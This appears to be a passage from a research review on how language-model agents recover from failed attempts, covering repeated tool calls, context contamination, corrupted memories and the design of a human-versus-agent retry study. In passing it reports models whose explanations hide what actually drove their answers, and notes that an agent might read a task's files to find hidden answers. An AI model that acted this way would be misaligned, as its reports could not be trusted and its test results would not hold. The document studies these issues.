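Replacing exact calls in the context with summaries made Qwen3-8B repeat calls more often. *DeLoop* (2026) compared an agent that kept its full history with one whose harness summarised older steps. The agent with the full history repeated a call in 29.0% of runs. The agent with summaries repeated calls that were still in its context in 25.2% of runs, and it also repeated calls that the harness had summarised. It apparently lost track of what it had done, even though the summaries were supposed to list past actions and results. These counts include every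 repeated call, whether or not it had failed.

Repetition may not keep fading as models improve. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) explains that repetitive text became less of a problem as models grew and their training data improved, but severe loops returned with reasoning models. Those models' training examples contain a lot of backtracking and reflection, which may encourage loops. The paper is about repeated text in a model's reasoning, so repeated tool calls may not have followed the same pattern.

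#### Does a failed attempt contaminate the next one?

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a model of what happens when failed attempts stay in the context. An agent succeeds on its first attempt with probability *p*₀. After a failure, its context is contaminated, and every later attempt succeeds with a lower probability, *p*₁. Its chance of success within *K* attempts is

*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀) × [1 − (1 − *p*₁)^(*K*−1)].

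Yang applies this to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of real software problems on one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, it would have solved 98.6% within three, 17.4 points more than it did. Yang's formula matches the 81.2% when *p*₁, the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure, is 11.3%. Assuming eight steps per attempt, the chance of an error at each step would be 7.1 times as high after a failure as on the first attempt.

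Yang calculated *p*₁ from the same 81.2%, so the match is not evidence for contamination. The formula would have fitted any result between 76.1% and 100%. Differences in difficulty between tasks could also explain the shortfall. Suppose an agent always solves 69.3% of the tasks, never solves 17.1%, and has an even chance on each attempt at the other 13.6%. It will solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, without any contamination.

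Yang's other data make it more plausible that differences in task difficulty explain Verdent's shortfall. USEagent, which started each retry afresh, solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved 86.7% within five. This shortfall is more than twice as large as Verdent's, even though USEagent had no earlier failures in its context. Yang acknowledges that task difficulty explains USEagent's shortfall.

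Yang recommends always clearing the context before a retry. This advice follows from the assumption in Yang's model that a failed attempt lowers the chance of success. But the frontier agents in *LEAF* recovered more often when they kept their history, and Gumaan's small agent repeated itself most when the harness deleted the record of its failures.

### False reports that helped an agent

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, altered the record differently, by giving an agent false reports of what its actions had done. The agent had to open a lockbox, a puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in a hidden pattern. It chose one part to move at each step and had to work out the pattern from the results.

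In a simulation with GPT-4o, the harness reversed the reported outcome of each action with a fixed probability. The agent solved 23.3% of trials when the reports were accurate and roughly two thirds (about 2.85 times as many) when 40% of them were reversed. Its success fell again at higher reversal rates. Each success rate is based on only 30 trials, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

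The agent is very unlikely to have diagnosed the lockbox better from reports that were wrong 40% of the time. Zenkri and Brock suggest that the wrong reports broke up repetitive sequences of actions. These loops were about 26% less common at the 40% error rate than with accurate reports, and the agent succeeded more often in conditions with fewer loops.

The experimenters controlled the false reports, so the reports probably caused the higher success rate. The role of loops is less certain. Zenkri and Brock counted as a loop any sequence of three or more actions that occurred at least twice in a trial. Random choices among only four parts would usually produce such a repeat within 20 steps. Successful trials end early, which leaves fewer steps in which a repeat could occur. Fewer loops could therefore be partly a result of success rather than its cause.

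The same researchers used OpenAI's o1 to control a real robot. The model succeeded in 80% of trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of the lockbox, but reached that rate after 11 steps with images and 15 with the description. It misread the result of an action far more often with images. A scripted strategy based on how people solve such puzzles used exact descriptions and succeeded every time, so accurate information did not in itself hurt performance.

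### Corrupting histories and lessons separately

Many agents carry full records of earlier runs, short lessons drawn from those runs, or both into later tasks. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use the content of each, across four memory systems, 13 models and nine sets of tasks.

Researchers altered the agent's full histories by emptying them, shuffling their steps or replacing them with histories from unrelated tasks. They altered the stored lessons by emptying them, damaging some of the words, or replacing the text with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols. If the agent's success rate changed, they took this as evidence that it had relied on the content.

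Altering the histories usually reduced success much more than altering the lessons did. G-Memory, a system that shares experience among several agents, solved 78.4% of the household tasks in ALFWorld with Qwen3-235B. Success fell to 47.8% when the researchers replaced the reference histories with irrelevant ones, but only to 77.6% (one fewer task solved out of 134) when they replaced the lessons with meaningless symbols. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agents' own histories reduced success from 75.4% to 47.0%, while altering the lessons made little or no consistent difference.

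Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern in ExpeL, a system that gives an agent both successful examples and lessons. It scored 53% on HotpotQA with intact lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones. Altering the histories changed the score more. On two other sets of multi-step questions, Qwen3-32B's scores hardly depended on the histories or the lessons, perhaps because it could answer many of the questions from what it had learned in training.

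The histories in this study recorded successful runs, which gave the agent examples of what to do. A drop in success after altering them therefore does not show that agents learn from records of failure. Replacing a good example with an unrelated one may also mislead the agent, which would lower its score by more than the good example had raised it.

#### What an unchanged score can mean

An unchanged score does show that the altered words made little net difference to success on those tasks. The agent may have ignored the lesson, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but there are other possibilities:

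- The lesson may have told the agent something it would have done anyway.
- The histories may have contained the same information, so the agent could do without the lesson.
- The damaged lesson may still have been readable. In a published example, markers replace a few words, but the advice to check a person's exact name is still clear.
- The lesson may have helped on some tasks and harmed on others, leaving the total about the same.

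An overall score doesn't show how many tasks an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. Zhao and colleagues examined such cases among web tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping site, the published percentages fit 31 cases out of 187 tasks. The overall score still rose with the lessons, so more than 31 other tasks must have changed from failure to success. Some of these changes would have happened between any two runs, but the lessons clearly affected some of the agents' actions. In one case, an agent had to find the refund for a cancelled order. It had a lesson against opening an order's details if the total was already visible, so it reported an amount from the list and failed. Without the lesson, it opened the details and succeeded.

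Redundant histories can't explain the results for ReasoningBank, a system that supplies only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols often made little difference. Having some text in that position may have mattered more than its content.

Making a lesson more accurate does not guarantee success either, as the corrected reflections in *Honest Lying* showed.

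### Showing the agent a different failure

A more direct way to test a failure record is to swap it for the record of another failure. Rong He (2026) did this in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* with small models that revise their own written instructions. The model read about either its failure on a target question or a failure on another question of the same kind, then rewrote its instructions and tried the target question again.

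| Agent | Extra repairs after reading about the target failure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +20.0 points | +8.5 to +31.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | +6.7 points | −0.6 to +14.0 |
| Agent that uses tools | −0.8 points | −5.3 to +3.6 |

The content of the record therefore affected what Qwen3-4B repaired, but the other two results could be due to chance. Even for Qwen, repairing the target did not reliably improve the score on new questions. In an earlier experiment, the record included the correct answer, and one revision copied "Answer: 11" into the instructions.

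That experiment also produced a clear case of misdiagnosis. The instructions contained a planted rule to write counts in words, so the agent answered "five" where the grader expected "5". When diagnosing these failures, the agent could see its answer, the correct answer and the rule that caused the difference. Seven of its 12 diagnoses mentioned the rule, but six of those wrongly said that the agent had failed to follow it. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

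He also analysed public records of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify their own code. For each modification, OpenAI's o1 read about one failed task, usually chosen at random, and proposed an improvement. Of 145 modifications, 12 repaired the task that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected if the choice of failure had made no difference. There is no sign that the changes were directed at the failure o1 had read about, but o1 was asked for general improvements, so this doesn't prove that it diagnosed the failures poorly.

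### Correct answers without new evidence

Agents can also keep an answer when they receive new evidence. In *AbductionBench* (2026), eight models had to name the actor in a case as 15 to 25 pieces of evidence arrived over several turns. They named the same actor at every turn in 78.5% of 400 episodes. They moved from a wrong first answer to a correct final one in only seven episodes, and from a correct answer to a wrong one in two. Many of the unchanged answers were wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna's first answers, for example, were right only 24% of the time. But nobody told the models that they were wrong, so the test does not show how they would have responded to a recorded failure.

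Conversely, an agent's answers can improve even though it has found no new evidence for them. In *AstronautBench*, Yu and Tian (2026) followed agents through eight rounds of *Outer Wilds*, a game in which the world resets after about 22 minutes and only the player's knowledge carries over. After each round, the agent had to answer 164 questions about the world and cite the moments in its play that supported each answer. Two judge models checked whether those moments supported the answers.

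The agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol answered 24 questions correctly after the first round and 44 after the eighth. Its own evidence supported only 26 to 30 of the 44, depending on the judge. It uncovered no new clues in the game's log after the third round, although it kept reaching new places and adding to its notes. For 12 of the 21 answers that became correct after the third round, it cited only evidence from earlier rounds.

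The agent may have understood old evidence better on rereading it, which would be a real improvement. It may also have known some answers from training, or answered differently by chance. The net gain after the third round was ten, so the agent must have lost at least 11 correct answers while gaining 21. With one run and no altered records, the study can't separate these explanations. Removing or swapping the notes behind a newly correct answer, then asking the question again, would show whether the answer depended on them.

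## How to design a fair comparison, and the confounds to control

In TEC, Zhang, Zhan, Liu and Ai gave people and agents the same questions but had both reflect before every retry. Xie and colleagues planted known causes of failure and included retries without memory, but tested no people. A single study could combine these methods to measure how much reflection helps people and agents, whether their reflections are correct, and whether the next attempt follows from them.

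### The basic design

People and agents work on the same tasks, in which the obvious approach fails for a reason that the researchers planted. They get up to three attempts at each task, with the same limit on actions. After a failure, they all see the same message, which states only that the attempt failed and how many attempts remain. They then retry under one of these conditions:

- Reflection: the person or agent writes down the cause of the failure and a planned change before trying again.
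- Plain retry: the person or agent tries again without writing anything. People remember what they did, so the agent keeps the record of its failed attempt.
- Memory-free retry, for agents only: the control for luck.

Software randomly assigns each person to reflection or plain retry. It reveals the assignment only after the first failure, so that knowing it can't influence the first attempt. Xie and colleagues similarly didn't tell their agents that they could retry until the agents had failed. Each person stays in one condition throughout, because someone who has filled in several reflection forms may keep asking themselves the same questions without one.

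Researchers can assign agent runs at random in the same way, but copying a failed first attempt and continuing it under every condition, as in *VRL-Bench*, gives a more precise comparison. They can't copy a person, so the human groups have to be larger.

### One task from first failure to scored retry

Suppose the task is to book a courier on a mock website for a 90 cm parcel that must arrive by Friday. One courier is much cheaper than the rest, and most people and agents choose it. In one version, that courier takes nothing longer than 80 cm. In another, its depot is closed on the collection day. The task has six versions, each with its own cause of failure and remedy, and they look identical until the first booking fails. The site also has a quote form that accepts or rejects trial entries without using up an attempt, so anyone who looks for the cause can find it.

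Someone who ignores the evidence and changes one of the six things at random has a 1/6 chance of success on the second attempt. If they never repeat a change, their chance of success by the third attempt is 2/6, so the second attempt is the better test of diagnosis.

A participant in the reflection group might go through the task like this:

1. She chooses the cheapest courier, enters the parcel's length and submits the booking, which fails.
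2. The site tells her that the attempt failed and that two remain, then opens the reflection form.
3. She writes that the parcel may be too long for this courier and that she will divide the contents between two shorter boxes. The site locks the text so that she can't revise it later.
4. On her second attempt, she enters a length of 60 cm in the quote form, which accepts it. She books two short boxes, and the booking goes through.
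5. Coders score her reflection and the change she made.

The coders judge whether the diagnosis was correct, whether the strategy changed, and whether the change fit the diagnosis. They compare the diagnosis with the planted cause, and judge the change from the actions in the two attempts. Before collecting data, the researchers list what counts as a new strategy, which includes dividing the parcel but not correcting a phone number. The invented records below all come from the version in which the parcel is too long.

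| Written diagnosis | Second attempt | Diagnosis correct | Strategy changed | Change fits diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel too long | Two short boxes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parcel too long | Later collection day | Yes | Yes | No |
| Depot closed | Later collection day | No | Yes | Yes |
| Depot closed | Two short boxes | No | Yes | No |
| Website busy | Same booking again | No | No | – |

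Both bookings with two short boxes succeed, but only one follows from a diagnosis. Although the plain-retry group produces no written diagnosis to score, coders can judge in every condition whether the second attempt addressed the planted cause.

It is better to keep these scores separate. *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge model to give each reflection a single grade from 0 to 3, based on whether it names the decisive actions, agrees with the outcome, cites only steps that took place and gives concrete advice. A reflection that identifies the right cause but offers a vague plan could get the same grade as one that offers a clear plan but identifies the wrong cause. The check on cited steps is worth reusing because it catches reflections about events that never happened.

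#### Hiding who wrote the record

Coders who expect agents to repeat themselves may be more likely to see repetition in an agent's record than in a person's. In the think-aloud study of ARC-AGI-3, Liu and colleagues had a language model annotate human and agent records separately, so any inconsistency between the two sets of annotations could look like a difference between people and agents.

Model prose is often easy to recognise even after names are removed, so researchers can have an assistant reduce every record to the same short form, with one line for the cause, one for the plan and a list of actions. A second assistant should check a sample against the originals in case the summary has made a vague diagnosis sound precise. To test whether the short form hides the source, the coders can guess whether each record in a balanced set came from a person or an agent. If they are right much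 more than half the time, they can still tell the two apart.

The coder who judges fit should not know whether the retry succeeded, because knowing that a change worked can make it seem sensible. Two coders should score the same sample independently. High agreement is possible for some of these judgements. In *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), two raters sorted 100 model reflections into effective, redundant and harmful ones, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.81.

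### Comparing real pairs with shuffled ones

A change can fit a diagnosis by coincidence. If half of all participants blame the parcel's length and half divide the parcel, a quarter of randomly matched diagnoses and changes will fit for that reason alone. To measure how often this happens, researchers can pair each diagnosis with the change from another participant's record, mix these shuffled pairs with the real ones, and have coders judge them all without knowing which are which.

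Suppose 60 of 100 real pairs from people fit, compared with 35 of 100 shuffled pairs. The excess is 25 points. On the 0-to-1 scale used for repeated errors, this is

(60 − 35) / (100 − 35) = 0.38.

If the two sets were independent samples, the 95% interval for the excess would run from about 12 to 38 points. People's changes would clearly be related to their diagnoses, but it would be hard to say how closely.

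Suppose that 75 of the agents' 100 real pairs fit, and 70 of their shuffled pairs also fit. The agents' changes fit their diagnoses more often than people's do, but only five more real pairs fit than shuffled pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. This could happen if the agents blamed the parcel's length and divided the parcel nearly every time, whatever had gone wrong.

The shuffle must pair diagnoses with changes from the same kind of task and the same group. A diagnosis about a courier would never fit a change made in a card game, so shuffling across tasks would make almost any set of reflections look diagnostic. The shuffle should mix all six versions of the courier task. If every version had the same cause and everybody found it, shuffled pairs would fit as often as real ones, and the test would miss a link between diagnosis and change.

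Shuffling also gives a baseline for how often diagnoses would be correct by chance. *AEL* (2026) describes an agent that manages an investment portfolio and, in its reflections, labels the recent market as rising, falling or flat. The labels matched a simple price-based rule in 40 of 49 cases (82%), compared with about 39% after shuffling.

### Whether the reflection drove the next action

Even a large excess doesn't show why a diagnosis and a change go together. A participant may first decide to divide the parcel and then write a diagnosis that justifies it. A model may respond to the record of its failure and make little use of its own reflection. It produces each action from everything in its context, so the action need not depend on the explanation.

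*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) is part of the research on whether models' explanations are faithful, meaning that they report what produced the output. In a well-known experiment, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons for the choice and did not mention the pattern. An agent's reflection could likewise give a sensible reason for a change it made because of something else in its context.

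To test whether a reflection affects what an agent does next, researchers can change the reflection and leave the rest of the context alone. In the courier task, they could replace a reflection that blames the parcel's length with one that blames the depot's opening hours. If the agent then changes the collection day, the reflection influenced its action. If it still divides the parcel, it is probably working from the record. But an agent that follows any reflection it is given is not diagnosing well. Ideally, it would act on a correct reflection and reject a wrong one after checking it against the quote form.

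*AEL* includes a test of this kind. When the experimenters replaced each reflection with one from another period of the same run, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio (its return relative to its volatility) fell from 2.13 to 1.54. Without any reflections, it was 1.68. The paper calls the fall its cleanest evidence that the content of reflections matters. But each version was run only five times, and results varied widely between runs, so a gap of this size could be due to chance.

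Liu, Shi and colleagues compared more kinds of replacement text, though they used the reflections for training. They trained a small model to behave without a reflection as it would when shown one. The table gives its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Text used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reflection on the same problem | 73.3% |
| Generic advice to check each step | 67.8% |
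| Only whether the attempt was right or wrong | 67.2% |
| Reflection on another problem, of similar length | 66.5% |
| None | 65.8% |

The content clearly mattered, but the diagnosis may not have been what helped. In the published example, the matching reflection works out the area of a triangle and gives the answer, 6. A study of live retries should check whether its reflections contain solutions and report the results with those reflections excluded.

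### Unequal first failures and answers known in advance

Recovery rates cover only the tasks that someone failed, so people and agents may be recovering from different problems, as they may have been in TEC. Planted causes reduce this difference but don't remove it, since the best *LEAF* agents solved about half the cases on their first attempt. Researchers can calculate recovery for each task, then average across tasks using the same weights for both groups. They should also separate failures due to the planted cause from slips such as a mistyped postcode. *LEAF*'s software helps with this by recording when an agent triggers a trap.

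Another option is to give everyone the same record of somebody else's failed attempt. This makes the starting points equal, but Xie and colleagues object that it skips the stage where an agent makes an error and has to notice it. It would work better as a second experiment than as a replacement for the first.

An agent may also appear to recover from an error because it saw the puzzle and its solution in training. Liu, Shi and colleagues checked for this by searching their training set for any run of eight tokens that also appeared in a test question. They found three matches among 500 problems in one test, all of them common mathematical phrases. The search covered only the data they had used, not the data the original model had learned from, and developers of frontier models rarely publish their training data. New tasks with randomly chosen causes of failure are safer. Even if an agent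 has seen the courier website before, it can't know which of the six causes applies this time. Human participants should also say whether they recognise the task.

### Information, tools and harnesses

If people see a web page and agents receive a text summary of it, one group may have a clue that the other lacks. *CogGym* (2026) avoids part of this problem by storing each experiment in one file, which software converts into both a web page for people and a prompt for models. It also collects new human responses to check that the converted experiment reproduces the original result.

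The same information may still be harder for one group to use. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on a distinction between performance and competence. A model may have the ability being tested but do badly because of how researchers administer the task. An agent that can't operate the site's calendar will fail to change the collection day, even if it diagnoses the problem correctly. Researchers can check for this by telling a separate group of people and agents the cause, as Xie and colleagues did with agents. If the people or the agents still often fail, the task is testing something other than diagnosis.

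Reports of human tests often leave out the details needed to judge such differences. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that process images. Forty-nine gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and how the human test differed from the AI test.

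The harness can also confound the comparison. It may shorten the agent's history, or it may already tell the agent to rethink after a failure, so that even the plain-retry condition includes that instruction. Xie and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 in three general-purpose agent harnesses, and its success within three attempts ranged only from 49.2% to 54.2%. Adding rules about how to retry, as in LEAF-Lite, made a larger difference to GPT-6.1 Sol. A fair study would use at least two harnesses and save the exact input to every model call. It should also prevent the agent from accessing the task's code. *LEAF* runs each agent in a sealed environment because a capable agent might otherwise find the hidden cause in a file.

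### Memory, practice and fatigue

In the plain-retry condition, the agent keeps the record of its first attempt because people remember theirs. Comparing people with agents that have no such record would mix the benefit of remembering a failure with the benefit of reflecting on it. The match is still inexact, because an agent may have every action word for word while a person may remember only the main ones. Letting people look back at a log of their actions would reduce this difference.

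People also learn from one task to the next. After three rejected bookings, they may start using the quote form before submitting anything. An agent that starts each task with no record of earlier ones can't do this. Researchers can either give each person a single task, which is expensive, or give agents the same sequence of tasks as people and let them keep their records from task to task. Both groups should receive the tasks in random order.

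Practice can also distort the comparison between reflection and plain retry. If reflecting on early tasks helps people avoid errors on later ones, the reflection group will fail fewer tasks, and those it still fails will tend to be harder. Reflection could then lower the group's recovery rate even though it prevented errors. Researchers should therefore also compare the share of all tasks solved, including those solved at the first attempt, and analyse each person's first failure separately.

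People may get tired during a session, writing careful reflections in the first half hour and copying them in the second. Agents don't tire, but a long history can make them less reliable. Researchers can keep sessions short for people and randomize the task order so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same tasks. For agents, they can record the context length at each attempt and check whether errors increase with it.

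### Giving up, pay and effort

If people can quit, those who continue are likely to be the ones who were making progress. Suppose people fail their first attempt at 100 tasks, then recover on 60 and give up on 20. Their recovery rate is 60%, but excluding the tasks they gave up on raises it to 75%.

The think-aloud study selected its players at several points. People who didn't finish a practice game within ten minutes could not continue, and anyone who gave up on a main game, or spent an hour on it without winning, was not offered the rest. Liu and colleagues then kept only completed games. This suited their aim of describing how people learn a game, but a study of recovery has to keep everybody. It should count giving up as a failure and report how often it happened, and do the same for an agent that stops early because it wrongly believes it has succeeded.

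Pay affects how long people persist. Someone on an hourly wage has little financial reason to think hard about a fifth failure, while a bonus for each solved task gives them one. Agents receive no pay, but their developers and users limit how much text they can generate and how long they can reason. Giving people and agents three attempts each therefore doesn't equalize their effort. Researchers should choose a bonus and a reasoning setting in advance, keep them the same across conditions, and report the time and tokens that each attempt took.

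Researchers can also test whether merely mentioning money changes a model's behaviour. *Artificial Effort* (2026) varied whether the prompt offered payment for correct answers and whether it asked the model to act like a human, and included a neutral prompt that did neither. The neutral prompt is best for the main comparison, since an agent told to act like a person might imitate human mistakes.

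### When the reflection form changes behaviour

Asking people for a reflection may change how they solve a problem. In *Protocol Analysis* (1993), the standard work on thinking aloud, Ericsson and Simon argue that explaining thoughts is more likely to change people's thinking than saying thoughts as they come. A form that asks for a cause and a plan requires an explanation, so people may behave differently after filling it in than they would unprompted.

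The form in a retry study should ask for a diagnosis once and accept "I don't know" as an answer, because repeated questioning may make people more doubtful. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined a randomised trial in which people reflected on their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering the same programme's questions in a written survey. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful. The survey asked for each decision once, while the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most were the most doubtful at the end. They may have hesitated because they already had doubts, so this doesn't prove that the pressing caused their doubts.

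Comparison with the plain-retry group shows whether the form has an effect, but not why. Writing also makes people pause and gives a model more text to work from, which could explain an effect. A further group could spend the same time, or write the same amount, on something irrelevant to the failure, such as a description of the website's layout. If that group recovers as often as the reflection group, the improvement did not come from diagnosis.

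### Temperature and repeated runs

When the sampling temperature is very low, memory-free retry repeats the first attempt almost exactly, which makes reflection look better than it should. Agents make careless errors at very high temperatures, and a second try will fix them. Researchers should use the developer's normal temperature in every condition and repeat part of the study at a different one.

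Studies often compare a single agent run with many people. The think-aloud study, for example, ran each agent configuration once per game. One run can't show how often an agent would succeed. In *LEAF*, Claude Opus 5.5 retried the same 15 failures in two separate rounds, told only that it had failed. It solved five (33%) in one round and eight (53%) in the other, so a study with only one round could have reported either recovery rate.

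*Artificial Effort* used 20 independent runs for each model and task. Repeated runs give a much better estimate for that model, but 20 runs of one model are not comparable to 20 people, because the runs share the same tendencies. A claim about agents in general needs several models, and the analysis should treat runs of the same model as related. Weatherhead and colleagues did this in one of their comparisons by grouping results by model when they calculated uncertainty.

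### How many failures the study needs

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that researchers rarely used statistical tests. These tests are especially important in a retry study because only the failed first attempts count towards recovery, which makes the sample smaller.

Suppose people recover from 74.5% of their failures, as in TEC, and agents recover from 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

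*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

failures. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection. With *p*₁ = 0.745 and *p*₂ = 0.60, this gives

7.84 × (0.190 + 0.240) / 0.0210 ≈ 160.

If 56.6% of first attempts succeed, as they did for people in TEC, researchers need about 370 first attempts per group to get 160 failures.

The formula assumes that every failure is independent. Ten failures by one person contain less information than ten failures by ten people, because some people are better at recovering than others. If each person contributes *m* failures and the correlation between them is *r*, the required number grows by a factor of

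1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

With ten failures per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 305 failures. Failures on the same question are also correlated. Giving both groups the same questions removes part of this problem, but a study with six questions can't support a general conclusion, however many people answer them. *VRL-Bench* accounts for related cases by calculating its intervals for MiniWoB from 64 families of exercises rather than 640 individual cases.

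Counting each retry separately can also mislead. Cheng and colleagues report that 66% of retries with reflection succeeded, compared with 39% of fresh starts. Both kinds of retry began from the same failed first attempts, and a task that keeps failing adds another failed retry each time. Fresh starts eventually fixed nearly as many of the failed tasks as reflection did.

Testing whether reflection helps people more than agents requires an even larger study. If reflection raises people's recovery rate from 60% to 74.5% and leaves agents' at 60%, researchers need about 340 failures in each of the four groups, or 1,360 in total, to detect the difference between the two effects, before allowing for clustering.

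### What different results would mean

Similar recovery rates would not prove that people and agents recover in the same way. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models on text versions of psychological tasks, including one that involves spotting items that match an earlier one. Like people, the models made more errors on items designed to mislead them than on control items, but they also made far more false alarms on ordinary items than people did. The interpretations below therefore combine recovery rates with the scores for diagnosis and change. They assume a study large enough that a finding of "no difference" comes with a narrow interval around zero.

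| Result | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Reflection helps people but not agents, and only people's real pairs fit more often than shuffled ones | People act on their diagnoses, while the agents' reflections have little connection with their retries |
| Reflection helps both groups equally, and the excess over shuffled pairs is similar | People and agents make similar use of reflection on these tasks |
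| People recover more often than agents by the same margin with and without reflection | People recover better, but not because they write reflections; they may diagnose errors silently |
| Agents do equally well with reflection and plain retry, and better than without memory | Agents learn from the record of a failure and gain nothing more from writing about it |
| Agents do equally well in all three conditions | Agents gain only from having another try |
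| Reflection beats plain retry, but unrelated writing helps just as much | The pause or the extra text helps, not the diagnosis |
| Diagnoses are mostly correct, but real pairs fit no more often than shuffled ones | The agent or person identifies the cause but doesn't act on it |
| Diagnoses are mostly wrong, but changes fit them | The agent or person acts consistently on a mistaken belief, and needs better evidence more than another prompt to reflect |
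| Strategies change often but seldom address the planted cause | The agent or person is trying alternatives without having found the cause |
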